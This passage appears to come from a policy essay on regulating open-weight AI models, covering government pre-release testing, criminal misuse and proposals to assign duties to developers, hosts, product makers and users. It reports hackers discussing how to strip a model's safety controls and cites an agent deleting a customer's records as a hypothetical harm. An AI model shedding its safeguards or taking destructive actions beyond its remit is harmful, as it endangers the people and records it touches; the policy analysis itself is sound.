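These results were preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the browser test. The UK institute planned fuller tests once the weights were released. It had already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and CAISI had evaluated an earlier Kimi model in 2025.

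The assessment shows that a government can evaluate a foreign model before its weights are public, at least when the developer first offers the model as a service. The government could then warn hospitals or banks about what the model can do, or use the results to decide which models its own agencies may run. But the testers had no power to delay K3, and their findings had no automatic consequences.

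The results also became outdated quickly. By September, according to an American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. A government that relies on such tests has to repeat them for each major release, and perhaps for the most widely used derivatives.

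### Users whom the duties don't reach

These laws barely restrict a person who runs a model privately. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to personal, non-professional use, China's measures cover services offered to the public, and US government purchasing rules cover agencies and their suppliers. Ordinary criminal law still applies if the person uses the model to commit a crime, but the police may learn of it only afterwards.

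Criminals have no reason to obey a rule about which models they may use. Attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. The House committee, relying on public reports, says the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on using DeepSeek would not have deterred someone prepared to break into a bank. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to strip its safety controls.

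National rules also don't stop people abroad from using a model. If the EU forced a model off its market, a company in Brazil could still run it and use it to attack or defraud Europeans. R Street asks whether restricting access to one model controls the ability itself or only determines who can use it easily.

MacCarthy replies that making a dangerous model harder to use is still worthwhile, and he proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach these companies. The ban would not remove every copy, but ordinary companies would stop using the model and casual users would have more trouble finding it. He looks to cooperation with China to address offshore use, and thinks Washington would have more influence if developers had to meet its safety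 rules to sell in the American market.

Evidence on how people use large models supports the first part of his reply. Few people have the chips to run K3 themselves, so most of its users depend on a host. The House committee began its investigation with Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker Anysphere, all of which could be identified and asked for documents. DoorDash's co-founder had said publicly that the company used Kimi for some tasks. Rules for firms like these would cover many of the people affected by a model, most of whom never chose it.

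The share of users these duties cover is a poor measure of the danger they remove. If 99 percent of K3's use passed through regulated companies, the remaining 1 percent could still include nearly everyone who wanted to attack a hospital. Duties on companies work best against harms from careless business use, such as an agent deleting a customer's records or a chatbot's maker accidentally weakening its refusals. A company can prevent such harms by testing the model it actually runs and limiting what that model may do.

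In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal proposes dividing the duties among four groups. Developers would answer for testing a model and deciding to release it, hosting sites for showing where it came from, product makers for what it can access, and users for deliberate misuse. In the hospital's case, Moonshot would have to test K3 before publishing it, and the hospital would decide whether the model could change a patient's record without a doctor's approval.

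He would let a government block a release only if the model would make mass casualties or a comparable disaster much easier to cause and blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. The second condition is hard for one country to meet alone. A hospital can limit its own copy of K3 whatever governments decide.
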